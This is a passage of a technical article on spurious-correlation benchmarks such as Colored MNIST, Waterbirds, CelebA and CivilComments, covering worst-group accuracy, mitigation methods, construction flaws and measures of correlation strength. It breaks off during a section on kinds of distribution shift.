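# Constructed and natural spurious correlations in group-annotated benchmarks

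## What group-annotated benchmarks measure

Group-annotated benchmarks are datasets for testing whether a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, relies on the wrong evidence. Each example has one label for the correct answer and another for a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that correlates with the answer in the training data but should not decide it. Neural networks do pick up such features, sometimes in important applications. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

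The builders of some of these benchmarks added the misleading feature themselves. They coloured handwritten digits to make Colored MNIST, and pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds to make Waterbirds. In others, such as CelebA (faces of celebrities) and CivilComments (comments from online forums), the correlation was already in the data. This difference raises the questions of whether controlling the correlation makes a benchmark less relevant to real data, and whether a training method that performs best on the first kind of benchmark also performs best on the second.

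### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell spoons from forks on 1,000 photographs. Most of the spoons happen to lie on a blue cloth and most of the forks on a white one. The shape of the cutlery is the core feature, which the classifier is meant to use, and the colour of the cloth is the spurious attribute. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of cutlery and two colours make four groups. The two small groups, spoons on white and forks on blue, break the correlation and are called minority groups.

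| Group | Photographs | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, model trained to resist the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on blue | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| Spoon on white | 50 | 40% | 84% |
| Fork on blue | 50 | 60% | 86% |
| Fork on white | 450 | 98% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | 1,000 | 93.2% | 89.5% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 40% | 84% |

If new photographs come in the same proportions as the old, the ordinary model's average accuracy is (450 × 98 + 50 × 40 + 50 × 60 + 450 × 98) / 1,000, or 93.2%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the column. The ordinary model's average accuracy is almost four points higher than the second model's, but its worst-group accuracy is 44 points lower. A rule based only on the cloth, not the cutlery, would be right 900 times in 1,000. It would have a higher average accuracy than the second model but score zero in both minority groups.

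Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. This average doesn't distinguish between groups, and the minority photographs make up only a tenth of it. Real networks show a gap between average and worst-group accuracy much like the invented one's. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary networks whose accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to spot blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of even the worst group correctly on their own training data, so they had fitted the rare examples but often misclassified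 new ones of the same kind.

Average accuracy can mean different things in different papers. Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, as in the table. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, instead test on equal numbers of every combination, which would give the ordinary cutlery model 74%. Worst-group accuracy avoids this ambiguity, but it doesn't measure precision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of the examples they assigned to a class belonged there. For a medical classifier, that would mean more false alarms.

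### How the mitigation methods work

A mitigation method is a training method meant to reduce reliance on the spurious attribute. The simplest ones balance the groups. One form of resampling discards data until every group is the size of the smallest, which would leave 200 of the 1,000 cutlery photographs. Reweighting keeps all the data but gives rare examples more weight, so that one spoon on white counts as much as nine spoons on blue. Both methods need a group label for every training example. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) also tests versions that balance only the classes and therefore need no group labels. Class balancing would not help with the cutlery photographs, because there are already 500 in each class.

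Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the average loss in the group where that loss is highest, whereas ERM minimizes the average loss over all examples. During training, it shifts weight towards whichever group is doing worst, so it too needs group labels in training. It also needs strong regularization, meaning limits that stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, because a network that fits perfectly has no loss in any group and leaves the objective nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, where Group DRO scored 41.1% in the worst group, the same as ERM. It scored 86.7% after they raised the penalty on large network weights.

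Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the idea that an ordinary network learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set in which all groups are equally large. They supported the idea with a network trained on Waterbirds images in which background and bird always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Standard DFR needs no group labels in the training set, but it uses those in the validation set (the held-out data for tuning) to fit the new layer.

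Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is a method for guessing which training examples belong to minority groups. It trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. The hope is that, after so little training, the first model has learned little besides the cue, so its mistakes are mostly examples where the cue misleads.

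In Learning from Failure (LfF), Nam and colleagues make a similar guess continuously by training two networks together. They deliberately bias the first with a loss function that emphasizes the examples it learns easily. In training the second, they weight each example by the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. The weight is therefore near one for examples that only the biased network gets wrong, and near zero for examples that the biased network learns easily.

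| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Only for model selection |
| Reweighting or resampling by group | Yes | For model selection |
| Group DRO | Yes | For model selection |
| DFR | No | To fit the last layer and for model selection |
| JTT | No | For model selection |
| LfF | No | For model selection |

A method that needs no group labels in training may still depend on them heavily for model selection, which is the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and of when to stop training. Researchers in this field usually select models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. When Liu and colleagues used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, and LfF's fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. Idrissi and colleagues saw drops of 10 to 24 points,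 averaged over four benchmarks, for every method they tried.

Yang and colleagues found a partial solution that needs no group labels, which is to choose the model that performs best on its worst *class*. Models chosen this way averaged less than two points below the best available choice across their benchmarks, but fell five points below it on CelebA. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone must also know what the spurious attribute is before they can label groups. No selection rule removes this difficulty. Benchmark builders know the attribute, but a hospital with a new set of scans may not.

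### From drawn cues to collected data

Benchmarks differ in how much of the correlation their builders made. In the most constructed ones, such as the coloured digits, the builders draw the cue onto the input and can set the correlation strength (how well the cue predicts the label in training) to any value. Next come pasted composites, such as Waterbirds and UrbanCars. UrbanCars sets cars from one photograph collection into street and country scenes from another. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a survey of the field. In generated scenes, a simulator or an image generator renders the whole picture to order. The same survey describes an experiment with simulated houses in which painting the rooms different colours sent a robot to the wrong place.

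Some benchmarks use natural images sampled to a chosen ratio. The photographs are real, but the builder discards some until the groups reach the desired proportions. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) made versions of CelebA with increasingly strong correlations between label and attribute. Such datasets fall between constructed and natural because the builder sets the strength of the correlation in otherwise natural data. Fully natural benchmarks use data as collected, with whatever correlation it happened to have.

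Papers label these benchmarks inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Yang and colleagues count Waterbirds among twelve "real-world datasets", while Jiang and colleagues list it as synthetic. Kirichenko and colleagues describe not only Waterbirds but also CelebA and CivilComments as benchmark problems constructed to highlight spurious features. Classifying benchmarks by the origin of the cue is more useful. A benchmark is constructed if its builders created the correlation by drawing, compositing or generating the inputs, and natural if the inputs and correlation came with collected data.

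Even when a benchmark's spurious correlation is natural, people choose how to define the groups, so a model's worst group depends on those choices as well as on the data. The faces in CelebA are annotated for many traits, and someone picked blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier must spot contradictions, the spurious attribute is the presence of any of four negation words, and a longer list would have produced different groups. CivilComments has two sets of groups in current use. The standard test uses sixteen overlapping groups, toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. Group DRO cannot handle overlap, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

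### What might carry over

External validity is how well a benchmark result holds for data outside the benchmark. *Making Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes several forms, including ecological validity (whether the result holds on data distributed differently from the training data) and convergent validity (whether other ways of measuring the same thing agree). The argument for constructed benchmarks is that a builder can change the background without changing the bird, so any change in accuracy has a known cause. But a pasted background may be easier to learn or ignore than the cues in real data. Real photographs also tend to contain several cues at once, some of them unannotated.

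Whether that worry is justified depends on what one hopes to carry over, and there are three candidates.

One kind of result is a mechanism, a claim about why models fail. Nam and colleagues give an example from Colored MNIST. They trained a network to name the digit on images where colour matched the digit 99% of the time. Its accuracy on balanced test data was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading cue, the bias barely changed accuracy. They conclude that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. That claim isn't specific to coloured digits and could well hold for faces and comments too.

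Predicting the size of an effect is much harder than explaining why it occurs. In the ERM results of Sagawa and colleagues, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 37 points on Waterbirds and 54 on CelebA. The same explanation fits both failures, but nobody could have computed one gap from the other.

Most users of these benchmarks want to know whether the ranking of methods will hold on their own data, for example whether DFR will still beat JTT. Evidence from elsewhere in machine learning suggests that rankings can hold even when scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, review the evidence on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models scored 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health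 AI* (2026) reports a similar result for medical prediction. The ranking of algorithms on randomly generated tasks largely held on clinically meaningful ones, though the study used only two datasets.

These cases concern overall performance, however, and mitigation methods, unlike general-purpose models, each rely on their own assumption about the data. JTT relies on the first model's mistakes containing plenty of minority examples. Liu and colleagues found that the worst group made up 19.1% of the mistakes on Waterbirds, 9.4% on CelebA and only 2.2% on MultiNLI, compared with about 1% of the training data in each case. A method can therefore drop in the ranking because its assumption fits the new data less well, even if the models there fail for the same reason as before. In published results, Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds came second from last on NICO++, a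 collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. That pair is a harsh test, since Yang and colleagues do not list spurious correlation among the problems of NICO++.

Some rankings of methods are also too uncertain to apply to other benchmarks. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues measured 87.1% for Group DRO, 87.6% for reweighting by group and 89.1% for resampling by group, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for Group DRO over repeated runs. A different order on another benchmark would not by itself be evidence that results on constructed and natural benchmarks disagree.

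## How four standard benchmarks were made

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds use manufactured images so that the misleading cue matches the label at a chosen rate. Manufacturing the images introduced some errors into Waterbirds. Turning CelebA and CivilComments into benchmarks required fewer decisions.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, coloured it to test a training method of the same name (IRM). IRM compares several training sets, or environments, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The test therefore needed two training environments in which colour predicts the label to different degrees, and a test environment in which the relation is reversed. The recipe has four steps:

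1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

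Colour predicts the label better than the digit does because it follows the noisy label, not the digit itself. Of 100 images of a 7 in the first training environment, about 75 keep the label 1, and of those 60 are red and 15 green. The other 25 have the label 0, and of those 20 are green and 5 red. So 20 of the 35 green 7s have the label 0, the label for low digits, which makes 0 the best guess for a green 7. In the second environment the same guess is right three times in four. Even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly does best in training by following the colour whenever colour and shape disagree.

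| Environment | Shape matches final label | Colour matches final label |
|---|---|---|
| First training | 75% | 80% |
| Second training | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

Without the label noise in step 2, shape would always predict the label, and a network could minimize its training error by recognizing the digit. The noise makes shape less predictive than colour in training, so that ERM relies on colour, as the dataset's design intends. Arjovsky and colleagues' ordinary network scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, close to the 85% and 10% that a rule based on colour alone would get. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Any classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%, so IRM's 66.9% is a much stronger result than it would be if 100% were achievable.

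Later researchers changed nearly every step of this recipe but kept the name. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) keeps the label noise and the reversed test colours, but the task is to tell even digits from odd ones. *Correct-N-Contrast*, by Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), uses five classes and five colours, and colours the test images at random. Nam and colleagues' version has ten classes, and colour matches the digit 99% of the time. Accounts of the original recipe differ on the dataset's size. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives 30,000 images for each training environment, while *Fishr* (2021) gives 25,000 as half of the dataset.

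A score on "Colored MNIST" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. A network that uses only colour would score 10% on the original test and about 20% on Zhang and colleagues' test, where colour matches the class by chance one time in five. A network that recognises every digit correctly would score 75% on the original, whereas Nam and colleagues' network reached 96.4% on their version after training on unbiased images.

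The two-class and ten-class versions also pose different problems. In the two-class original, colour predicts the training labels more accurately than the digit does. In Nam and colleagues' ten-class version, the digit is at least as accurate as colour, so a network that relies on colour must do so because colour is easier to learn. A method could solve one of these problems without solving the other.

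Small changes to how coloured MNIST is built have changed results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test of IRM, using its creators' code, on a version with two labels and two colours for each label. IRM did no better than ERM under either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, although a greyscale network solved the task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a version that swaps the roles, so that colour is the reliable feature and the digit the misleading one. The swap leaves the abstract problem unchanged, but one failure of the practical form of IRM showed up most clearly after it, because the network processes colours and digits differently. The benchmark's builder chooses which cue is "core", and that choice affects how hard the benchmark is.

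### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two collections of photographs. The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which covers 200 species and includes an exact outline of the bird in each photograph. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of each type of bird on the matching background.

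| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The builders of Waterbirds chose to put 95% of each class on its matching background, but the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds comes from CUB, where landbirds are more than three times as common. The two minority groups therefore differ greatly in size, even though each is 5% of its class. Idrissi and colleagues mistakenly swap land and water throughout their table of counts, and Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, wrongly describe landbirds on water as one of the two large groups.

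Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test set and set aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation, giving 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each type of bird on each background so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. If waterbirds are as common in the test set as in training, about 670 test images show a waterbird on land. With the backgrounds split as in training, there would be about 67, and an accuracy of 80% in that group would have a standard error of about five points instead of one and a half.

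The balanced validation set makes Waterbirds easier for some methods. It should hold about 140 images of waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. DFR fits its last layer to validation images, so it can learn from more than twice as many of these images as a method that uses only the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a balanced validation set is untypical. Validation data split off from a real dataset will usually have the same skew as the training data, which could make tuning by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

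### Faults in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (2022) documents two faults in Waterbirds. Some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. And some landbirds were labeled "waterbird" because of their species' names. The researchers removed the images with extra birds by hand, corrected the labels and released a new version.

On the corrected version ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, and *MaskTune* compares this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the original. It would be a mistake to credit the repair with all 21 points. The two figures come from different training runs by different teams, and ERM's results on the uncorrected images vary enormously:

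| ERM on Waterbirds | Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Original | 39.5% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Original | 60.0% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Original | 74.9% |
| *MaskTune* | Corrected | 80.8% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Original | 85.5% |

The third row comes from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). The faulty version has the highest score in the table, so differences in tuning and stopping point can easily affect the score more than the repair does. Measuring the effect of the faults would require comparing scores before and after the repair, with identical training.

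Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, describe a newer set of bird images modelled on Waterbirds. Their species table still lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, probably because a text search for terns matched the letters "tern" in all three names. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three mislabelled species account for about 177 photographs, or roughly one in fifteen of the supposed waterbirds.

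If those three are the only wrong species, a model that recognised every bird correctly would score about 93.5% in the waterbird groups, because its correct answers for the mislabelled birds would count as errors. A network may score higher by learning the wrong labels, since the training set contains them too. This limit matters mostly for the highest-scoring methods. Roder and Schweighofer reached 93.8% in the worst group with one variant of their method, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds during training. At that level, further gains on the original version may partly reflect how well a network has learned the wrong labels, such as "waterbird" for a meadowlark.

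The extra birds are harder to quantify. They probably do the most harm in images of landbirds on water, where a gull in the background and the ocean itself both support the wrong label.

Pasting also leaves traces, such as hard edges and birds at odd sizes or in odd places. Every image in the four groups is a composite, so the edges don't predict the label. They could still make the bird easier to find than in an ordinary photograph, and so make the core feature easier to learn. Roder and Schweighofer provide some indirect evidence that crude editing matters little in training. They had to fill the holes left by the old birds before pasting new ones onto the backgrounds. Filling them with the image's average colour instead of using a generative model lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

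Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the original CUB photographs and using a vision-language model to label each background as land or water. They can therefore no longer put a bird on whichever background they choose.

### CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made CelebA into a group-annotated benchmark without altering its images. They used its official split (162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test images) and two of its existing annotations, with *Blond_Hair* as the label and *Male* as the spurious attribute. They call everyone not annotated as blond "dark", though this class presumably includes people with grey or red hair.

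| Training images | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Choosing a different pair of traits would have produced a different benchmark from the same faces. Pham and colleagues also use a version with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious attribute. Its smallest group, people with earrings but no lipstick, has 4,516 training images, more than three times as many as the blond men. In one of their experiments with ordinary training, the widest networks had a worst-group error close to 50% on the hair task and about 30% on the lipstick task. Because the faces were the same, the difference of about 20 points came from the choice of label and attribute.

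The choice of groups also affects the methods that train on them. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training Group DRO on the wrong groups. They replaced gender with lipstick and added four traits unrelated to the intended correlation (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face), which made 64 groups when combined with the binary label. On the original four groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it trained on the right groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong regularization. A roughly right attribute was enough for most of the gain, so Group DRO may still help when the groups in new data have to be guessed. But lipstick is closely correlated with gender, and a worse guess might have helped much less.

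### CivilComments

The eight identities in CivilComments are male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion. A comment about Muslim women belongs to both the female and the Muslim groups, so the sizes of the sixteen standard groups add up to more than the number of distinct comments they contain.

Idrissi and colleagues give the counts for the coarse version, which merges the eight identities into one attribute and has 269,038 training comments:

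| Training comments | Mentions an identity | Mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |

Yang and colleagues use a different version, with 148,304 training comments and all eight attributes. Its largest group has 31,282 comments and its smallest has 1,003. The rarest group makes up about one comment in 148 in this version, compared with about one in 21 in the coarse version. "CivilComments" counts are therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't say which version it used.

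Merging also makes some errors harder to detect. A classifier might treat harmless comments about Muslims as toxic but handle harmless comments about men well. With four groups, both kinds of comment fall into the same group, so the good results on comments about men hide the errors on comments about Muslims.

The coarse counts look unlike those of Waterbirds, whose builders made the groups that break the correlation rare. Here, comments that mention an identity are toxic more often than the rest, so the cue is misleading for harmless comments that mention one, yet these form the second-largest of the four groups. Toxic comments are scarce whether or not they mention an identity. A method designed to find rare exceptions to a cue may therefore be solving a somewhat different problem on these data.

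The list of eight identities is also a choice. A comment that attacks disabled people and mentions none of the eight counts as mentioning no identity.

### What came with the natural data

Researchers can set the strength of the correlation in CelebA and CivilComments only by discarding data. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) did this with CelebA, making eight tasks from different facial traits and sampling the images so that gender went with the label at a rate of 95%. This gives some of the control that Waterbirds offers, but it can increase a rare group's share only by removing examples from the other groups.

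The same limit applies to testing. Sagawa and colleagues point out that they could balance the Waterbirds test set only because they generated the images. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's test set as in training, they make up about 170 of its nearly 20,000 faces, and an accuracy of 80% in that group has a standard error of about three points. A fully balanced test set would keep only about 680 faces. For MultiNLI, the benchmark of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the data and moved half of it into the validation and test sets, which gave them more rare examples to measure but made the training set smaller.

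Natural data also contain other cues that are correlated with the chosen one. Lipstick worked fairly well in place of gender, which shows how closely the two are linked in these photographs. A network that does badly on blond men may be using make-up, hair length, clothing or some mixture of these, and the group labels don't distinguish between these cues. The water scenes in Waterbirds also contain several cues, such as colour and texture, but the builders can replace the whole background without changing the bird.

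Annotation errors are a third thing that builders inherit, and they affect small groups especially. The CelebA training set has 66,874 men who are not labeled blond. If annotators had wrongly labeled just 1% as many men, about 670, as blond, those errors would make up nearly half of the 1,387 "blond men", and the benchmark's most important number would largely measure agreement with bad labels. Even a far lower error rate would matter. One can correct a wrong label in Waterbirds by looking up the bird's recorded species, but correcting one in CelebA would require looking at the face again.

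## How strong and how widespread the correlations are

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each type of bird appears on the matching background by design, but a classifier that uses the background has to predict the bird from it. Of the birds on water, 85% are waterbirds, and of the birds on land, 98% are landbirds. In CelebA, where the correlation occurs naturally, 98% of the men are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond. The natural correlation looks weaker, at least for women, though how much weaker depends on the measure.

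### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that existing benchmarks misrepresent real data, and they propose two measures to show it. The first, bias magnitude, applies to one value of the spurious attribute at a time, for example to water backgrounds but not to backgrounds in general. For a value a, it is

KL(P(y), P(y|a)) = the sum over all labels y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / P(y|a))

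Here P(y) is the share of all training examples that have label y, and P(y|a) is the share among examples with value a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The magnitude is zero if the labels are distributed among examples with value a just as they are overall, and it has no upper limit.

Simpler measures can mislead. In CelebA, 24% of women are blond, compared with 15% of all people, so being a woman makes blond hair more likely. A measure that ignored this base rate would instead link being a woman to non-blond hair, because 76% of the women are not blond. A measure that only counts how much uncertainty about the label remains can also fail. Suppose that 90% of all cutlery were forks but 90% of the cutlery on blue cloths were spoons. The uncertainty would be the same on blue cloths as overall, although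 the best guess would change from fork to spoon.

The second measure, bias prevalence, is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 1 for existing benchmarks, so every example carries a predictive value of the cue. They report only 0.08 for the correlation between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet. For the correlation between race and risk level in COMPAS, a table of risk scores that a commercial algorithm gave to convicted criminals, they report 0.15.

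### Waterbirds and CelebA compared

We can calculate the same measures for Waterbirds and CelebA from their training counts. Waterbirds make up 0.23 of the Waterbirds training images overall and 0.85 of those with water backgrounds, so the magnitude for water backgrounds is 0.23 × ln(0.23/0.85) + 0.77 × ln(0.77/0.15), or 0.96.

| Attribute value | Share of training images | Associated label | Base rate of that label | Rate with this value | Magnitude |
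|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 26% | Waterbird | 23% | 85% | 0.96 |
| Land | 74% | Landbird | 77% | 98% | 0.43 |
| Female | 58% | Blond | 15% | 24% | 0.03 |
| Male | 42% | Not blond | 85% | 98% | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.1, both backgrounds in Waterbirds count as biased, so its prevalence is 1. In CelebA, only the male group counts as biased, so the prevalence is 0.42. This agrees with the claim that natural correlations are less widespread, but CelebA's prevalence depends heavily on the threshold. It would rise to 1 at a threshold of 0.02 and fall to zero at 0.2.

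The results also depend on the order of the two distributions in the formula, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping them lowers the magnitude for men from 0.18 to just under 0.10 and CelebA's prevalence at the original threshold to zero. But in the original order, an attribute value that never occurs with some class has infinite magnitude, even if very few examples have that value.

Yang and colleagues use normalized mutual information to summarize the correlation for the whole attribute in a single number. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the attribute. Dividing it by the average of the label's and the attribute's own uncertainty gives a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (each determines the other). They report 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA, and calculating the values from the training counts gives the same results.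 For Waterbirds, the mutual information is 0.373, the label's uncertainty is 0.542 and the attribute's is 0.572. For CelebA, the corresponding values are 0.058, 0.421 and 0.680.

The constructed correlation is about six times as strong as the natural one by this measure, but less than three times as strong by Cramér's V, another reported measure of association (0.87 against 0.31). Both measures rank the two datasets in the same order, but a ratio such as "six times as strong" means little without the name of the measure.

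In Waterbirds, predicting the label from the background alone gets 95% of the training images right, compared with 77% for always answering "landbird". In CelebA, predicting hair color from gender alone is no more accurate than always answering "not blond", because most women in the dataset, like most men, are not blond.

Gender still helps predict hair color in CelebA when the hair is hard to judge. The odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women (0.32 to 1) as for men (0.02 to 1). If a photograph is ambiguous, perhaps because of the lighting, a network that takes gender into account will often label a woman blond and a man not blond. But a network trained on CelebA has to learn something about hair to do better than a constant guess, whereas one trained on Waterbirds could ignore the bird and still do well in training.

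### Why both values of a cue seldom predict well

Kuang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect lower prevalence in natural data. For both values of a two-valued cue to predict a two-valued label strongly, the cue and the label must be about equally common. In CelebA, for example, women make up 58% of the training images and blond people 15%. Even if every blond person were a woman, only 26% of the women would be blond. The actual figure, 24%, is close to that maximum, yet the magnitude for women is tiny.

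The first proposition makes this precise. It uses a simplified measure of strength, which is the rise in the label's probability divided by the largest rise possible:

strength = (P(y|a) − P(y)) / (1 − P(y))

Suppose that this strength is above some threshold θ for both values. Let p be the share of examples with the first label and s the share with the cue value that goes with it. Then s must lie between two limits:

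θp / (1 − p + θp) ≤ s ≤ p / (p + θ(1 − p))

The lower limit holds because the more examples of the first label have one cue value, the fewer are left for the other. Given p and s, the strength for one value therefore determines the strength for the other. The upper limit holds because a common cue value cannot occur mostly with a rare label. As θ approaches 1, both limits approach p, so the two shares must match.

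For weaker correlations, the condition is much looser. Take a label that covers 15% of the examples, like blond hair:

| Strength required of both values | Permitted share of the matching cue value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% to 16% |
| 0.5 | 8% to 26% |
| 0.1 | 2% to 64% |

Women make up 58% of CelebA, which is inside the last range but far outside the other two. The proposition therefore rules out a strong two-sided correlation between gender and blond hair in these photographs, but not a weak one.

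Waterbirds meets the condition because of how it was built. In the dataset, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, so water backgrounds make up 0.95 × 23% + 0.05 × 77%, or 26%, of the images, close to the 23% that show waterbirds. Any dataset that puts an equally high percentage of each class on the matching background will have nearly matching shares, unless one class is very rare.

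The second proposition covers cues and labels that have the same uneven split, so one value is rare. As that value gets rarer, its magnitude rises and the common value's magnitude falls towards zero. The table applies Kuang and colleagues' formula to a correlation with a strength of 0.8 for both values.

| Share of the rare value | Magnitude, rare value | Magnitude, common value | Prevalence at 0.1 |
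|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the common value occurs with its label 98% of the time, only 8 percentage points above that label's base rate of 90%, so the cue adds little. The common value no longer counts as biased when the rare one falls below about 12% of the data. Kuang and colleagues' conclusion that high prevalence assumes evenly split labels and cues is too strong at a threshold of 0.1. Only 23% of the birds in Waterbirds are waterbirds, yet both of its backgrounds are well above the threshold.

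Both propositions concern shares, not whether a correlation is natural or constructed, and a builder can also create a correlation with unequal shares. CXRMultisite, one of the datasets that Yang and colleagues test, combines chest X-rays from two hospital collections. Its builders discarded scans until 90% of the pneumonia patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients from the other.

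Fewer than 2% of the patients have pneumonia, so this correlation is weaker than the one in Waterbirds, though it sounds almost as strong. The published group sizes imply that only about 13% of the scans from the first collection show pneumonia. The magnitudes are about 0.09 and 0.02, both below 0.1, so the prevalence at 0.1 is zero, lower than in CelebA. Low prevalence is therefore not a reliable sign that a correlation is natural.

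The odds ratio is a useful measure here because it does not depend on how common the labels and cue values are. It is the odds of the label with one value of the cue divided by the odds with the other, like the factor of 15 for blond hair. In the next table, the normalized mutual information comes from Yang and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from group counts. Every column except the first uses the coarse version of CivilComments. For MultiNLI, the odds ratio compares contradictions with the other two labels combined.

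| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Prevalence at 0.1 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 1 | 359 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 0 | 81 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.42 | 15 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.07 | 7 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0 | 2 |

The two datasets whose builders set the correlation have the highest odds ratios, so the odds ratios also support the idea that builders choose unusually strong correlations. But five datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the natural ones vary a lot.

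A single number for a whole attribute can also understate a strong cue, as in MultiNLI. Only 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, but 76% of those pairs are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. The magnitude for negation is 0.41, about the same as for land backgrounds in Waterbirds. Mutual information is low because it averages over all examples and the cue is rare.

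### Four kinds of shift

A small group can be hard for a classifier even if the attribute and the label are unrelated. Yang and colleagues therefore separate spurious correlation from three other problems. They treat each input as a combination of core features and attributes and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label given the input as a product of three terms:

P(y|input) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] × P(y)

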